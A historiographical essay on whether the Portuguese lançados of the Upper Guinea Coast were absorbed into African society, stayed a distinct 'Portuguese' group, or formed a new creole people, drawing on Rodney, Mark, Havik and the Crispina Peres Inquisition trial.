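Some Jesuits also thought that Christianity could not last without Portuguese rule. In 1587 Sebastião de Morais wrote from Lisbon that converting Africans brought little spiritual gain unless they were subjects of the king of Portugal. Barreira called for the conquest of the Bissagos Islands, off the coast south of Cacheu. Anyone who reasoned like this would have thought a Portuguese man who obeyed an African king was likely to lose his faith, even if he still worshipped as a Christian.

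Officials and merchants complained mainly about money. In 1600 the ship's captain João Barbosa reported that income from the trade around the Senegal would not have fallen if the tangomãos had stopped dealing with the enemy, meaning the French and English. Gadecki, who quotes him, adds that Barbosa blamed these foreigners for bringing iron that Africans made into weapons and used against the Portuguese. The leading families of Cape Verde also complained. Martins writes that English, French and Dutch ships were avoiding the islands to escape duties there, and that the islanders, already in economic trouble, asked the crown for a stronger presence on the coast and for clergy.

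Barbosa's complaint is good evidence that the settlers no longer obeyed the king. It also implies that he still counted them as Portuguese. Wolof traders sold hides to the French too, and a Portuguese captain might have regretted it, but he would not have called it disloyal. The tangomãos annoyed Barbosa because he thought they owed Portugal something.

At least one trader on the mainland evidently thought he still had a claim on the king of Portugal while living under an African ruler. In February 1606 Bartolomeu André, a Portuguese trader in Sierra Leone, wrote to the king of Portugal in support of a conquest there. By 1607 Barreira was calling him the captain and chief judge of the planned conquest. André may not have been typical, since Barreira had organised the letter and André stood to gain an office from it.

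### Rodney on dependence

The Guyanese historian Walter Rodney, in *A History of the Upper Guinea Coast, 1545-1800*, set out to describe European activity in the region only in relation to its African rulers, peoples and states. Histories of Portuguese expansion usually follow the ships and forts and treat Africans as background. In a history that starts from the African states, the lançados are guests who live there on their hosts' terms.

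Rodney's approach supports the first half of the absorption argument, that the settlers depended on their hosts, and Gadecki agrees on this point. Gadecki also accepts Rodney's observation that the settlers kept avoiding the crown even after it had recognised them. When official Portuguese authority arrived at Cacheu in 1605, illegal trade moved to places where officials had less control, and the port of Guinala on the Rio Grande may have overtaken Cacheu.

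The second half of the argument, that dependence turned the settlers into Africans like their neighbours, is much harder to find in Rodney. According to The Lakefront Historian's *Review of History of the Upper Guinea Coast by Walter Rodney* (2014), a blog review, he gave separate sections to the Europeans who lived between the two societies, to the grumetes and to the Afro-Portuguese traders. The Walter Rodney Foundation's *Walter Rodney Bibliography* (2022) lists his 1964 seminar paper, "The Rise of the Mulatto Trader on the Upper Guinea Coast, 1600-1800". If the settlers had simply been absorbed, no such group should have been left to rise in those centuries.

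Rodney thought the society destroyed on this coast was the African one. He argued that the slave trade created violent contradictions in relations between Africans and Europeans, and that these harmed the coastal peoples. By 1800 forces that the trade had set in motion were overwhelming them from both the interior and the sea. Citing him for the claim that the lançados disappeared into African society is therefore misleading. He showed that African rulers were strong enough to set the terms on which the settlers lived, which is a condition for absorption but does not prove that it happened.

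### Curtin on why brokers disappear

The American historian Philip Curtin offered a reason why such groups should disappear in the long run. In *Cross-Cultural Trade in World History* (1984), he wrote about trade diasporas, networks of merchants who settled in foreign towns, learned the local language and customs, and arranged trade between their hosts and outsiders. He argued that they tended to put themselves out of business. Buyers and sellers need a broker when they do not understand each other, but after trading through one for long enough, they understand each other well enough to deal directly.

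There were signs of this around Cape Verde by 1600. Almada had met French-speaking Africans there, and Gadecki notes that Barbosa reported some Africans who had married French women. A French captain could do business with such people without a lançado's help.

But the process restarted whenever new foreigners arrived, as the French, English and Dutch did in turn on this coast. Curtin's theory predicts that brokers will eventually lose their work, but not when, and the lançados' descendants were still trading three centuries after the first settlers arrived.

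A family that stopped working as brokers might go home, take up farming, or turn to another trade and still call itself Portuguese, so losing the occupation did not necessarily mean losing the identity. Curtin explained why the occupation tends not to last. To conclude from this that the settlers were absorbed, one must also assume that they kept a separate identity only because it was profitable. That is plausible, since they made their living from their knowledge of both sides, but it needs its own evidence.

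### The arithmetic of descent

Ancestry is easier to measure. Suppose a Portuguese man married an African woman, and every descendant married someone whose ancestors were all African. Their children would have half European ancestry, and the share would halve with each generation, reaching 1/32, or about 3 per cent, in the fifth. At 25 to 30 years per generation, the fifth generation descended from a man who settled in 1520 would have been born between about 1645 and 1670. By the tenth generation, the share would be below a tenth of one per cent.

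This assumes that nobody new arrives. Suppose instead that a fixed proportion *m* of the fathers in every generation are newcomers from Europe, and that all the mothers are still African. If *a* is the average European share in the present generation, the share in the next one is (*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*)/2. The results differ a good deal even when newcomers are few:

| Generation | No newcomers | One father in ten is a newcomer | One father in five is a newcomer |
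|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 27.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.4% | 22% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.8% | 17.5% |

If newcomers keep arriving, the share no longer falls towards zero. It settles at *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the fraction of fathers who are newcomers. That is about 9 per cent when one father in ten is a newcomer and 17 per cent when one in five is.

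Nobody knows the real value of *m*, but it was not zero, because men kept coming from Portugal and Santiago throughout the sixteenth century, and Gadecki describes traders of Jewish origin who came from Europe as a further wave of lançados. Many newcomers from Santiago had African ancestors. If the average newcomer was half European, the long-run figures fall by half, to between 4 and 9 per cent. Marriage within the community has the opposite effect. When the son of one settler marries the daughter of another, their children are still half European, and if everyone did this the halving would stop after the first generation.

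On any reasonable assumption, though, most of these people's ancestors were African within two or three generations. If being Portuguese had depended on ancestry, very few of them would have counted as Portuguese by 1650.

But people do not inherit identity in proportion to their ancestry. A nobleman in Lisbon also supplied only one thirty-second of the ancestry of his descendants five generations later, and they could still have his name and title. His case differs because their other ancestors were Portuguese too, so nobody had cause to question what they were. Still, it shows that a family can pass on a name and position intact while the founder's share of its ancestry shrinks. Children on the African coast inherited their fathers' standing as lançados in much the same way.

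### The people the sources miss

The settlers' neighbours did not always treat them as their own people, even after living with them for a long time. According to Guerreiro, the Portuguese at Cacheu had lived in the town of the Buramos, the local people, who sometimes robbed them. Manuel Lopes Cardoso, a man from Santiago, persuaded the Buramo king to let him build a fort downriver, saying it would protect ships from the English. He put artillery in it and built houses nearby, and the Portuguese moved out of the town. The Buramos decided he had tricked them, and in 1590 they attacked.

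Guerreiro claimed that ten thousand men took part, which is probably an exaggeration, and that the fighting lasted three days. The settlers won because some African women who were their friends had warned them which night to expect the attack. The warning shows how close the two communities had become, but when the fighting started, both sides still knew who belonged inside the fort. Guerreiro thought these settlers were Christian only in name, yet their neighbours still saw them as a separate people.

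The evidence from Cacheu concerns only those who moved to the fort. European visitors wrote about people who presented themselves as Portuguese, because these were the people they traded with. Lang doubts that the lançados' descendants stressed their Portuguese descent as much to African rulers as to the Portuguese. A settler's granddaughter who grew rice in a Beafada village and never met a ship's captain would not appear in these accounts. If most descendants lived as she did, the absorption view would be wrong only about those who stayed in trade.

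The population figures are too poor to settle whether the lançados were absorbed. Carvalho found just twenty "Portuguese" on the Gambia in 1635, although lançados had been trading on the river for several generations. Either few of them had ever settled there, or most of their descendants had by then become Mandinga.

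## The view that they remained a separate "Portuguese" people

Ninety-five years after Carvalho counted twenty "Portuguese" on the Gambia, the English company clerk Francis Moore found "Portuguese" in at least three places on the river and its creeks. He published his journal in *Travels into the Inland Parts of Africa* (1738). These "Portuguese" shared a visiting priest, and one of them was reputed to have a fortune of £10,000. Some of the families may have come from Cacheu or the islands since 1635, but they were living beside the Mandinga in the 1730s, and Moore had no trouble telling the two groups apart.

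### A town in two halves

Moore lived on the Gambia from November 1730 to May 1735, first as a clerk and then as a factor for the Royal African Company, the English company that bought slaves, ivory and beeswax there. Its main settlement on the river was James Fort, which stood on an island.

The town of Tancrowall stood on the south bank, about twelve leagues above the fort, and ran for half a mile along the water. "Portuguese" lived in one part and Mandinga in the other. Moore wrote that the "Portuguese" always had large square houses, while the Mandinga lived in round clay huts about twenty feet across, with roofs like beehives. The town had a church, and a priest who came from Santiago every year said mass almost daily during his stay. The "Portuguese" sent canoes up the river to trade once or twice a year, and Moore thought Tancrowall the richest town on it.

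When the company opened a post there in November 1730 to buy beeswax, it had to pay high prices because it was competing with Antonio Voss, whom Moore called "a noted Black Portuguese". Voss owned many household slaves and sent them in his canoes to every trading port upriver. He knew what each kind of goods cost in England and kept his warehouse full, while some of his neighbours were idle for half a year at a time because they had nothing to sell. English captains who traded independently of the company did much of their business with him.

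Skin colour cannot have divided the "Portuguese" of Tancrowall from the town's other residents, since the most prominent "Portuguese" there was black. Moore accepted the name but added the adjective "black", evidently because his English readers still expected a Portuguese to be white. At Geregia, a small town on a tributary, he found the "Portuguese" very civil and their Bagnun neighbours scarcely civilised. That judgement is prejudiced, but he based it on manners, and he ranked black "Portuguese" above other Africans.

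### Culture instead of colour

The art historian Peter Mark has made the fullest case that people like Voss formed a distinct group. In his 1999 article, he argues that Luso-Africans defined themselves by essentially cultural criteria. People on the coast called the children of lançados and African women *filhos de terra*, "children of the land", and generally regarded them as "Portuguese". The Cape Verde islanders, also of mixed descent, insisted just as firmly that they were Portuguese, and on the same grounds. Marriage and business linked the two populations throughout the sixteenth century.

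Comparison with the islands makes the mainlanders' claim to be Portuguese less strange. Moore copied into his journal a description of Santiago by the English navigator William Dampier. Dampier wrote that the islanders were generally black or of mixed colour, except for the governor, the bishop, some gentlemen and some of the priests, and that other priests were black. Santiago had a Portuguese governor and a cathedral. A "Portuguese" from Tancrowall could therefore point to people who looked like him and lived under the Portuguese crown.

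The group's African neighbours also normally defined identity by culture. Mark (1995), in *Constructing Identity*, notes that the northern Jola, the Mandinga and the Bagnun intermarried for centuries and frequently changed their cultural identification. The people now called Jola had no sense of shared identity before the late nineteenth century, so families on this coast were calling themselves "Portuguese" long before anyone there identified as Jola in the modern sense.

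That flexibility also counts against the view, because families that could adopt an identity could also abandon it. Mark does not think whole populations did so overnight, and in a dispute over an old place name he dismissed as improbable the idea that people had switched suddenly and consciously from Bagnun to Jola. If the "Portuguese" lost members, they presumably lost them family by family, and travellers' journals would show little trace of it.

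Jean Boulègue's 1989 book, *Les Luso-Africains de Sénégambie*, had already studied the group itself, from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. Mark drew on Boulègue and Brooks for the history of the trade, and added the question of how the traders' descendants saw themselves. His longest answer is *"Portuguese" Style and Luso-African Identity* (2002), a study of their houses.

### Trade and language

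Members of the group were traders almost by definition. In 1685 La Courbe counted ten or twelve households of "whites" at Geba, on the Geba River, all of them merchants. The quotation marks are Mark's. After some six generations in which nearly all the mothers had been African or Luso-African, few of these merchants can have looked white to a Frenchman. In local speech the word must have described a way of life at least as much as skin color.

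Trading set the "Portuguese" apart from the farmers around them, though other people traded too. Mandinga merchants ran the gold caravans, and the Floups (Almada's Falupos, among the ancestors of the modern Jola) also traded with Europeans. Voss stood out because he knew so much about both ends of the trade. A Mandinga merchant might have had equally good contacts upriver, but he probably knew less about English prices.

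Language is a weak marker of who was "Portuguese", because the creole that grew out of Portuguese was the ordinary trading language of the coast and outsiders learned it. In 1849 the French trader Emmanuel Bertrand-Bocandé wrote that almost all the Floups north of Cacheu spoke it very well, from which Mark infers that they were heavily involved in trade. Two and a half centuries earlier, Almada met Beafada men who spoke Portuguese. Someone who spoke neither Portuguese nor creole would have had trouble passing as "Portuguese", but speaking one of them did not prove that they were.

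Members of the group also spoke the languages their trade required. In *Review of "Portuguese" Style and Luso-African Identity* (2004), the historian Malyn Newitt repeats a remark from Mark's book, in which a contemporary wrote that one "Portuguese" woman trader spoke good Portuguese, French and English, which showed how extensive her commerce with these nations had been. Newitt points out the double meaning of commerce. Although the remark was a joke at her expense, it is also evidence that a "Portuguese" woman could run a large business of her own and deal directly with three sets of foreigners.

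### The priest's round

Catholic practice separated the "Portuguese" from Muslims and from followers of local religions. Evidence of such practice is better for Moore's time than for Guerreiro's, though still modest. Apart from an occasional call on the English governor, the priest from Santiago visited only Tancrowall, Geregia and Seaca, a very small town near the fort. The people of Seaca had a church but seldom used it, because the priest came only twice a year.

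A family on the Gambia in 1730 could therefore baptise its children and hear mass every year, whereas Guerreiro's tangomãos had gone twenty or thirty years without confession. The visits also show that the clergy of Santiago treated these three settlements as part of their flock rather than as peoples they hoped to convert.

The most useful testimony on religion concerns the Luso-Africans' neighbours. In 1606 Barreira reported that the Bijagos, the people of the Bissagos Islands, called images of Christ or the Virgin the *china* of the white man or the *china* of the Christian. They used *china* for their own sacred objects. Mark concludes that the neighbours thought every people had its own religion. They saw a crucifix as the Christians' shrine and used "white man" and "Christian" interchangeably for its owner.

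This is a rare case in which Africans classify the traders, although how the words reached Barreira is uncertain. He had been in the mission for little more than a year and knew little of the mainland, so he may have heard the phrase from a trader. The phrase also fits badly with Guerreiro's assumption that a Portuguese man who joined in African rites had given up his own. If each people had its own observances, a trader could take part in his host's out of courtesy and still have a *china* that everybody knew to be Christian. La Courbe's report that the "Portuguese" prayed differently in different company is as consistent with this explanation as with a loss of faith.

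### The houses

Only the houses would have left physical remains, and Mark relies on them most. *Peter Mark. "Portuguese" Style and Luso-African Identity* (Sweet 2005) describes them as rectangular and built of sun-dried brick, with whitewashed walls and either a continuous veranda or a vestibule at the entrance. Mark calls the style "Portuguese" because people on the coast associated it with the "Portuguese", but he thinks it owed more to Jola and Mandinga building than to Portugal. He also argues that it spread from West Africa to Brazil and from there to the Caribbean.

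Newitt objects that there is almost no first-hand evidence of what West African houses looked like before the nineteenth century, since there are no pictures and nobody has excavated any of the sites. He also finds the argument circular. People in many parts of the world built verandas to keep off the sun, and Afro-Brazilians brought building styles back to Africa in the nineteenth century, so we cannot tell from a late house what an early one was like. Mark himself accepts that different cultures invented the veranda independently.

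The objection seriously weakens the theory that the style travelled from Africa to Brazil, but it has much less effect on the idea that the houses marked out a group, since a house can do that wherever its design came from. If anything, an African design supports Mark's general case, since the building would then be "Portuguese" only because of who lived in it.

Newitt also understates the written record. Mark draws on Lemos Coelho in 1684, La Courbe in 1685, the French compiler Labat in 1728 and the traveller Mollien, who crossed the region in 1818. La Courbe noticed several houses in the Portuguese style at Guinala, well south of the Gambia. These witnesses are not all independent, since Labat probably copied La Courbe. Moore, though, wrote about a town he could have visited by company sloop, and he contrasted square houses with round ones. He did not mention whitewash or a veranda in that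 passage, so his account confirms the difference in shape but not those features. The evidence for the group's houses is thinnest for the sixteenth century, when the group was forming.

Building this way had practical advantages. Whitewash keeps insects off, and lime may help mud-brick walls last longer in a damp climate. A large house gave a trader room for the grumetes who bought wax for him in distant villages. But practical needs alone would not explain why the Mandinga at Tancrowall built round huts while their neighbours, in the same climate and busy port, built square houses.

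Rank may explain the difference in house styles. The Royal African Company housed some of its slaves in round huts at a small station opposite the fort, whatever their origins. Mark argues that the "Portuguese" style represented the Luso-Africans' wealth and power as well as their identity, and the two are hard to separate. Newitt, summarising Mark's book, writes that the "Portuguese" became "a status group within local societies", recognisable by their houses and their trade. He does not think religion or language neatly defines them.

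A status group can be quite separate without being a foreign people. The griots, whom Almada and others took for Jews, also lived apart from their neighbours, but they were still Wolof or Mandinga. If the "Portuguese" were a similar group, their square houses show only that they had a distinct place in African society, not that they were a separate people. Unlike the griots, however, the "Portuguese" had relatives and business partners on Santiago, which had a Portuguese governor, and the island's clergy sent them a priest every year.

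### Writers from the same world

Most early descriptions of the coast are classed as Portuguese. Horta (2000), in *Evidence for a Luso-African Identity in "Portuguese" Accounts*, puts the adjective in quotation marks because so much of their content came from Cape Verdeans and Luso-Africans. Almada was of mixed descent, and Donelha possibly was too. According to P. E. H. Hair, who translated both, they wrote down what was common knowledge among the islands' traders. They also used African oral traditions. Donelha's history of the Wolof wars merges events that happened far apart in time, as stories do after generations of retelling.

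The Jesuit reports depend on the same people. Barreira took much of his 1606 description of Guinea from island traders and from a manuscript of Almada's book. One of his informants on the Senegal valley was probably Henrique Vaz de Lugo, a Cape Verdean who had gone on a mission to Fuuta Tooro and was very likely of mixed descent. So missionaries who doubted that the settlers were still Portuguese got much of their knowledge of Africa from people they could have doubted in the same way.

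These writers recorded their own claim to be Portuguese, so the evidence for it does not depend on European visitors. Almada wrote of "our Guinea" and, in the same book, of "our India". He was petitioning the crown to colonise Sierra Leone, which gave him good reason to say "our Guinea". India had no bearing on his case, and when he called it "ours" he was writing as a Portuguese subject who regarded the whole empire as his.

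Horta (2013), in *"Nações", marcadores identitários e complexidades da representação étnica*, shows that the traders Almada, Donelha and Lemos Coelho also sorted the inhabitants of the coast into *nações*, "nations", by dress, weapons and warfare, religion, language and particular customs. In Horta's account, their method combined questions that European writers usually asked with West African ways of recognising people, beginning with the local names for each group. Almada first gave his opening chapter a title about the "customs and laws" of the Wolof, then changed "laws" to "dress".

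Horta is writing about African peoples here, but the Luso-Africans meet the same criteria. They had their own religion, trading language, style of house and name. Someone who classified people as Almada did could easily have listed them as another nation on the coast, regardless of their colour.

The method was not foolproof. In 1669 Lemos Coelho listed kingdoms by their dominant nation and put Sine under the Wolof, although most of its people were Serer. If a man who had spent years on the rivers could misclassify a whole kingdom, travellers could certainly have misclassified individual families as "Portuguese" or Mandinga.

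### Blood and colour

The Portuguese crown already judged people in another way when it gave out honours. Men who wanted to become knights of the Order of Christ, which the king controlled, had to show "purity of blood". Horta follows three cases from Guinea and the islands. Almada was the first man of mixed descent among the known residents of Ribeira Grande, the capital of Santiago, to receive the order's habit.

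Sebastião Fernandes Cação, who lived on the mainland coast, captured an English ship off Sierra Leone and took two Portuguese he found aboard to prison on Santiago. The king granted him the habit in 1593 and later called him a knight of the royal household. Cação needed a papal dispensation because of his ancestry, which Horta takes as strong evidence that he came from a New Christian family, or possibly a Muslim one. Vaz de Lugo, Barreira's informant, also asked for a habit. The king's advisers praised his knowledge of the Fula and Wolof countries, but he received only a post on Santiago, the usual answer to applicants of mixed descent.

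By this standard, ancestry could keep a man from an honour even when nobody doubted his loyalty. He still counted as Portuguese at this point, since the king was considering all three men as subjects who had served him well. Cação's case is especially strong evidence of this, because he lived where the lançados had lived as outlaws two generations earlier and was arresting other Portuguese for sailing with the English.

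A definition by colour went further, because it settled whether a person could be Portuguese at all. Under the cultural definition, a Luso-African could support her claim to be Portuguese with her house, baptism, business and speech. Under the colour definition none of this counted, and her claim was certain to fail because nearly all her ancestors were by then African. Moore's term "Black Portuguese" lies somewhere between the two definitions, since he described Voss by colour but classified him by culture.

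Colonial rule left little room for such a compromise. Newitt, citing Mark's book, reports that administrators tried to fit even building styles into their "imagined racial categories". A black Portuguese-speaking family in a square whitewashed house did not fit a scheme in which houses and their owners had to be either European or African. An official could call the family African and the house an imitation, or credit the house to a white settler who had since gone, but both explanations left out the people who had actually built it.

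This explains why Europeans stopped believing the claim, but not why families stopped making it. A community can keep a name for itself long after officials stop using it. The explanation does suggest caution about the later sources, because a nineteenth-century European who found only "Africans" in an old trading town may have been recording a change in his own categories.

### What the claim was worth

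Most of the evidence that the group kept its identity comes from what its members told Europeans they wanted to trade with. A captain new to the river would feel safer with a trader who called himself Portuguese, showed him a church and kept his goods in a square house. A sceptic can therefore suppose that these families identified as Portuguese when trading with Europeans and as Mandinga or Bagnun among their relatives. The sources don't rule this out for any particular family.

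Commercial advantage does not explain very well why Voss called himself Portuguese, though. The Royal African Company disliked competing with him, and the independent captains came because he had slaves, ivory and wax to sell. They would have bought from him whatever he called himself. English companies also dealt with Mandinga merchants, who never claimed to be Portuguese. By the 1730s the English ran the main fort on the river, so the name can't have brought him much extra business.

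The evidence from their neighbours is even harder to explain away. Mandinga families at Tancrowall lived beside the "Portuguese" part of the town all year round, including the months when no priest and few ships were there. African rulers lodged foreign traders in separate quarters, so the division may reflect a host's decision more than the traders' own wishes. But a host who gave Voss's people a separate quarter did so because he still thought of them as strangers, perhaps two centuries after the first of them had arrived. The Buramo attack on Cacheu in 1590 suggests the same for an earlier period.

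Mark and Horta both have partial answers to the sceptic. Mark can point to the houses, which cost money and stood there even when no customer was looking. He also describes an identity that changed over three hundred years, so a "Portuguese" of 1800 may not have meant by the word what his ancestor meant in 1550. Horta answers that men from this mixed world wrote many of the accounts themselves, so the accounts give their own view of who was Portuguese, even if Almada had his own reasons for presenting himself as a loyal subject.

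Neither answer explains what happened within the household. Newitt wanted to know how Portuguese families, who traced descent through the father, dealt with African lineages that traced it through the mother, and how they handled inheritance. He did not find this in Mark's book. The question matters a great deal to the view that they remained a separate people. If Voss's warehouse and canoes went to his sons, they could carry on as "Portuguese" traders at Tancrowall. If his wife's brothers had a claim on those sons, and his goods went to his own sister's children, the sons might have had to make their living among their mother's people, in round houses.

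## The view that they became a new people

Voss's sons would have lost his business to their cousins only if the family had to choose between the two rules of inheritance. The historian Philip Havik argues that the trading families of this coast kept both. *Silences and Soundbites*, his 2004 book on women and trade in the Guinea-Bissau region, and his 2022 article describe families who traced descent through both parents. A son in such a family could take over his father's canoes and still be a kinsman in his mother's village.

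If Havik is right, the settlers' descendants may have become a third people, with a language, family rules and religious habits of their own, rather than being absorbed or staying separate. Scholars call this creolization, the making of a new culture out of several older ones.

It was not unusual for new peoples to form in Africa. Malyn Newitt writes in *Africa and the wider world* that strong men who built states by attracting clients sometimes founded a new ethnic identity too, and thinks this is why Portuguese newcomers fitted in so easily. Havik mentions a similar process on the coast itself, where Mandinga ways had been spreading among other peoples. Some scholars link this to a "primary creolization" that began before the Portuguese came. If so, the lançados joined a kind of change that their hosts already knew.

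### The trading houses

In Cacheu, a trading family of this kind was a *gan*. Its members claimed a common founder, but they did not all descend from him. A gan took in outsiders as husbands and wives, as adopted children, and as wards and apprentices, and some of them were skilled household slaves. A family that recruits like this can survive even when almost none of its ancestry comes from its founder, so his share of the ancestry is a poor guide to whether the family will last.

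Families with connections on both sides had an advantage in Cacheu. In the early seventeenth century the town had about 1,500 residents, including a garrison mainly from Cape Verde. Including the slaves who lived in huts outside its perimeter, the total was well over 3,000. These figures come from the British Academy's *African Voices Introduction*, which Toby Green, Havik and Filipa Ribeiro da Silva wrote for their 2021 edition of an Inquisition trial.

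The town's only drinking water was in the territory of the neighbouring Pepel, whom Almada's generation called Buramos, and its food also came from outside. The Pepel set fire to the town's wooden houses several times, and the residents sent armies of slaves to burn nearby villages in return. A trader needed African kin to speak for him when the Pepel closed the path to the water, and Portuguese connections to have much standing with the captain, whom Lisbon appointed from 1615.

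Portuguese officials knew they did not control the leading families. In 1647 a church inspector, João de Almeida, advised Lisbon to remove some of the principal residents because they showed "a lack of affection for the King". In Havik's account, the trading lineages and other free Africans ran the praças until the Portuguese state reorganised its colonies in the 1830s. Many of the leading families sought local office, but they owed their position mainly to kinship and descent.

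### Women as heads of houses

Havik gives women the largest part in this history. Free and enslaved women together formed the majority in the settlements throughout the period of the slave trade, and wives tended to outlive their husbands. Malaria and yellow fever killed many people in Cacheu, and men who had just come from Europe probably died fastest. A woman from a trading family might marry a Portuguese officer, outlive him, and then marry and outlive a merchant from another lineage. She could gain goods and relatives from each marriage.

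Households centred on the mother, so a new husband often joined an existing household. In the absorption view, a European man founds the family and his descendants gradually lose what he brought, whereas in Havik's version the women hold the family together as European husbands come and go.

Portuguese law could strengthen a widow's position by allowing her to act as *cabeça de casal*, head of the household, which might give her control of all the family's property. This partly answers Newitt's question about inheritance. But Havik takes the legal point from a study of women's property on São Tomé, an island under Portuguese rule. A captain at Cacheu might have enforced the same law if the leading families let him. No Portuguese official could have enforced it on the Gambia in Voss's day, and a widow there kept the warehouse only if her husband's relatives and the local ruler allowed it.

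Some women certainly ran large businesses of their own, including Bibiana Vaz, a widow who helped lead a revolt at Cacheu in the 1680s.

### Earlier beginnings and wider effects

José Lingna Nafafé, in *Colonial Encounters* (2007), puts more weight than Havik on the settlers. Lang cites him on the languages of the second generation, whose members were already half African, and in the title of a 2015 essay Nafafé calls the lançados a "prelude" to Creole societies. The difference affects when a new people could have formed. The trading houses Havik describes needed towns, and the settlers did not fortify Cacheu until 1588. If the mixing began in the first households, a new people could have been forming while the lançados still lived with African nobles, miles from one another.

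A case from the 1540s supports an early start. According to the British Academy editors, Toby Green's 2012 book, *The Rise of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade in Western Africa*, argues from an Inquisition trial of that decade that New Christians were already borrowing West African masking and performance to mock the Catholic faith. They were mixing at least three traditions and had not needed several generations to learn how. But a group of friends can put on a satire for an evening, so it is much weaker evidence of a new people than a rule of descent would be.

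Green's book also argues, in Newitt's summary, that the creoles, Newitt's term for the islanders and their mainland descendants, had a profound effect on people who never joined them. The slave trade brought more violence, and Africans took measures to protect themselves. The trade also took coastal farmers' harvests to feed the slave ships. Newitt finds this rather one-sided, since farmers could also gain by growing more food and selling it. Even so, Green's argument complicates any comparison between the settlers' descendants and their neighbours, because the neighbours were changing too.

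### Kriol

The best evidence that a new people formed is their language. Kriol, or Guinean Creole, takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese, but a visitor from Lisbon could not understand it without learning it. Linguists usually distinguish a pidgin, a simplified speech that adults learn to talk with strangers, from a creole, which children grow up speaking and which can express anything its speakers need to say.

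Havik credits the Kriston, the Christian Africans who worked for the traders, with creating Kriol. They came from the Pepel, Beafada, Bagnun, Falupo, Bijago and Mandinga peoples, among others, and shared no mother tongue. Portuguese was the obvious source of words for a common language on the boats, because the traders already used it and it belonged to none of the crew's peoples. Children in the trading houses heard the new language every day from servants, wards and relatives, and some must have learned it as their first. The Kriston carried it along the rivers from Geba, Cacheu and Bissau.

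This account leaves out the Cape Verde islands, whose shipowners already employed creole-speaking African sailors before the lançados had their own boats. The acquaintance who helped Donelha buy cheaply on the Gambia spoke creole and had been a slave on Santiago. Some of the language therefore probably came from the islands, where people still speak a related creole, Kriolu, and the mixed crews of the rivers would then have adapted it. Nobody can measure how much the islands and the rivers each contributed, but both explanations depend on African sailors, and in both the Portuguese supplied little more than the words.

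By the 1660s Kriol was the common language of the traders at Cacheu. Many witnesses in the trial whose records Green, Havik and Ribeiro da Silva edited probably spoke it, and a scribe translated their words into Portuguese. Officials such as Ambrósio Gomes testified in Portuguese but knew at least one African or Creole language. Even witnesses from Portugal had usually learned Creole. The accused, a rich woman with a Portuguese father, addressed the court in Lisbon in Kriol, through an interpreter.

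She testified in the language of the trading towns, which makes it hard to describe her as simply Portuguese or simply absorbed. If her family had kept itself apart as a Portuguese people, she should have been able to speak to the Portuguese judges in Portuguese, and if it had merged with its African neighbours, she might have been expected to testify in Bagnun or Pepel.

Many people outside those towns also spoke Kriol, including most of the Floups north of Cacheu by 1849. The title of Havik's essay on the region, "Kriol without Creoles", sums up the difficulty. In Cape Verde the creole language is tied to a national identity, but in Guinea-Bissau Kriol became a shared second language whose speakers still belonged to many peoples.

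### The Kriston

*Kriston* comes from the Portuguese word for a Christian. The Kriston appear as grumetes in earlier Portuguese documents. By the seventeenth century they did much more than crew boats, and the British Academy editors list pilots, sales clerks, hired soldiers, craftsmen, small traders, healers and interpreters among them.

A young man usually entered the group through a trading house. The head of a gan became his guardian and patron, or he married into the household's circle, and either way he became a Christian. Some examples appear in the trial, including one involving the accused woman's husband. The relationship resembled the one between the first lançados and their hosts, except that the trader was now the patron and the African was the newcomer.

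The Kriston served patrons but also had their own institutions at Cacheu, Farim, Geba, Bissau and Ziguinchor, all ports under Portuguese jurisdiction. Officials complained that they were unruly and called them "Christians by ceremony" or "Christians of the land" because they kept African customs after baptism. The editors count the tangomás among the Kriston by this time. Missionaries accused these women above all others of witchcraft and superstition.

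The Kriston outlasted the merchant families, partly because of how each group made its living. A merchant house needed credit, imported goods and cargoes to sell, and for most of its history those cargoes were slaves. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1850, and the transatlantic trade nearly ended soon after. Havik writes that the trading lineages then turned to plantation crops, which failed to take hold in Portuguese Guinea. Pilots and carpenters had less to lose, because whoever ran the river trade, whether an old family or a new French or Portuguese company, still needed people who knew the channels and spoke the languages.

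The Kriston could also replace their losses more easily than the leading families, whose members needed a connection with the founder and enough wealth to keep up the position. A Pepel boy could become Kriston by living in the town, accepting baptism and learning Kriol, and every nearby village had boys who could do this. The Kriston did not need marriages to newcomers from Europe, which the merchant houses relied on for connections abroad. No direct testimony supports either explanation, but both fit what Havik and his fellow editors report about how the two groups lived.

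### Crispina Peres

The defendant in the trial was Crispina Peres of Cacheu. Green (2025) describes her in *The Heretic of Cacheu* as the town's most powerful trader. Her father was Portuguese and her mother African, according to *African Voices from the Inquisition* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the published edition of the trial. Her husband, Captain Jorge Gonçalves Francês, came from a New Christian family. The Inquisition arrested her in 1665 and took her to Lisbon.

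The Lisbon tribunal had held formal authority over the "Rivers of Guinea" since 1565, but only over baptised people. It had very few agents in Africa and relied on royal officials, priests and private informers. Peres's case grew out of inspections that Gaspar Vogado made for the bishop of Cape Verde in the 1660s. Capuchin friars who had arrived in 1660 helped hear witnesses in Cacheu. The file ran to almost 400 folios and covered events from 1646 to 1668.

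Her accusers charged her with African rites. She had taken treatments from *djabakós*, the healers of Senegambia, who would have been difficult to avoid in a town like Cacheu. One of the first Portuguese medical men to settle there was a surgeon and convict who came in 1644, and the British Academy editors cannot tell whether he ever practised. A Catholic hospice offered limited care. Most residents combined African remedies with what they knew of the European doctrine of the four humours, and the trading families had made local healing part of their daily lives.

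Islam also played a part. West African Muslim clerics made protective amulets, and by the seventeenth century people in Portugal wore small pouches derived from them, called *bolsas de mandinga*. Such amulets became an important issue in the trial. The accused, a baptised woman married into a family of Jewish descent, was on trial over both charms that came from Muslims and healers who followed African religions.

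Peres evidently did not think that calling a healer meant leaving the Church. Green (2021), in *How an Inquisition trial helped uncover ordinary lives and gender relations*, describes her moving and spirited defence of her beliefs and way of life. The trial gives some support to the idea of a new, mixed religion, because it concerns what a family did when someone was ill, not how it behaved in front of customers. But white residents of Santiago mixed their religion too, so religious mixing alone does not show that the families of Cacheu were a new people.

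The documents also show how differently people could classify Crispina Peres. In Fontes Historiae Africanae's *Crispina Peres Inquisition Trial* (2021), a transcript of the Portuguese text, the clerk who prepared the title page described her as "casta Banhū", of Bagnun stock. He also recorded that she was the wife of Captain Jorge Gonçalves Francês and a native and resident of Cacheu, but did not mention her father there. In Lisbon she was identified with her mother's people, although the court could try her only because she was a Christian.

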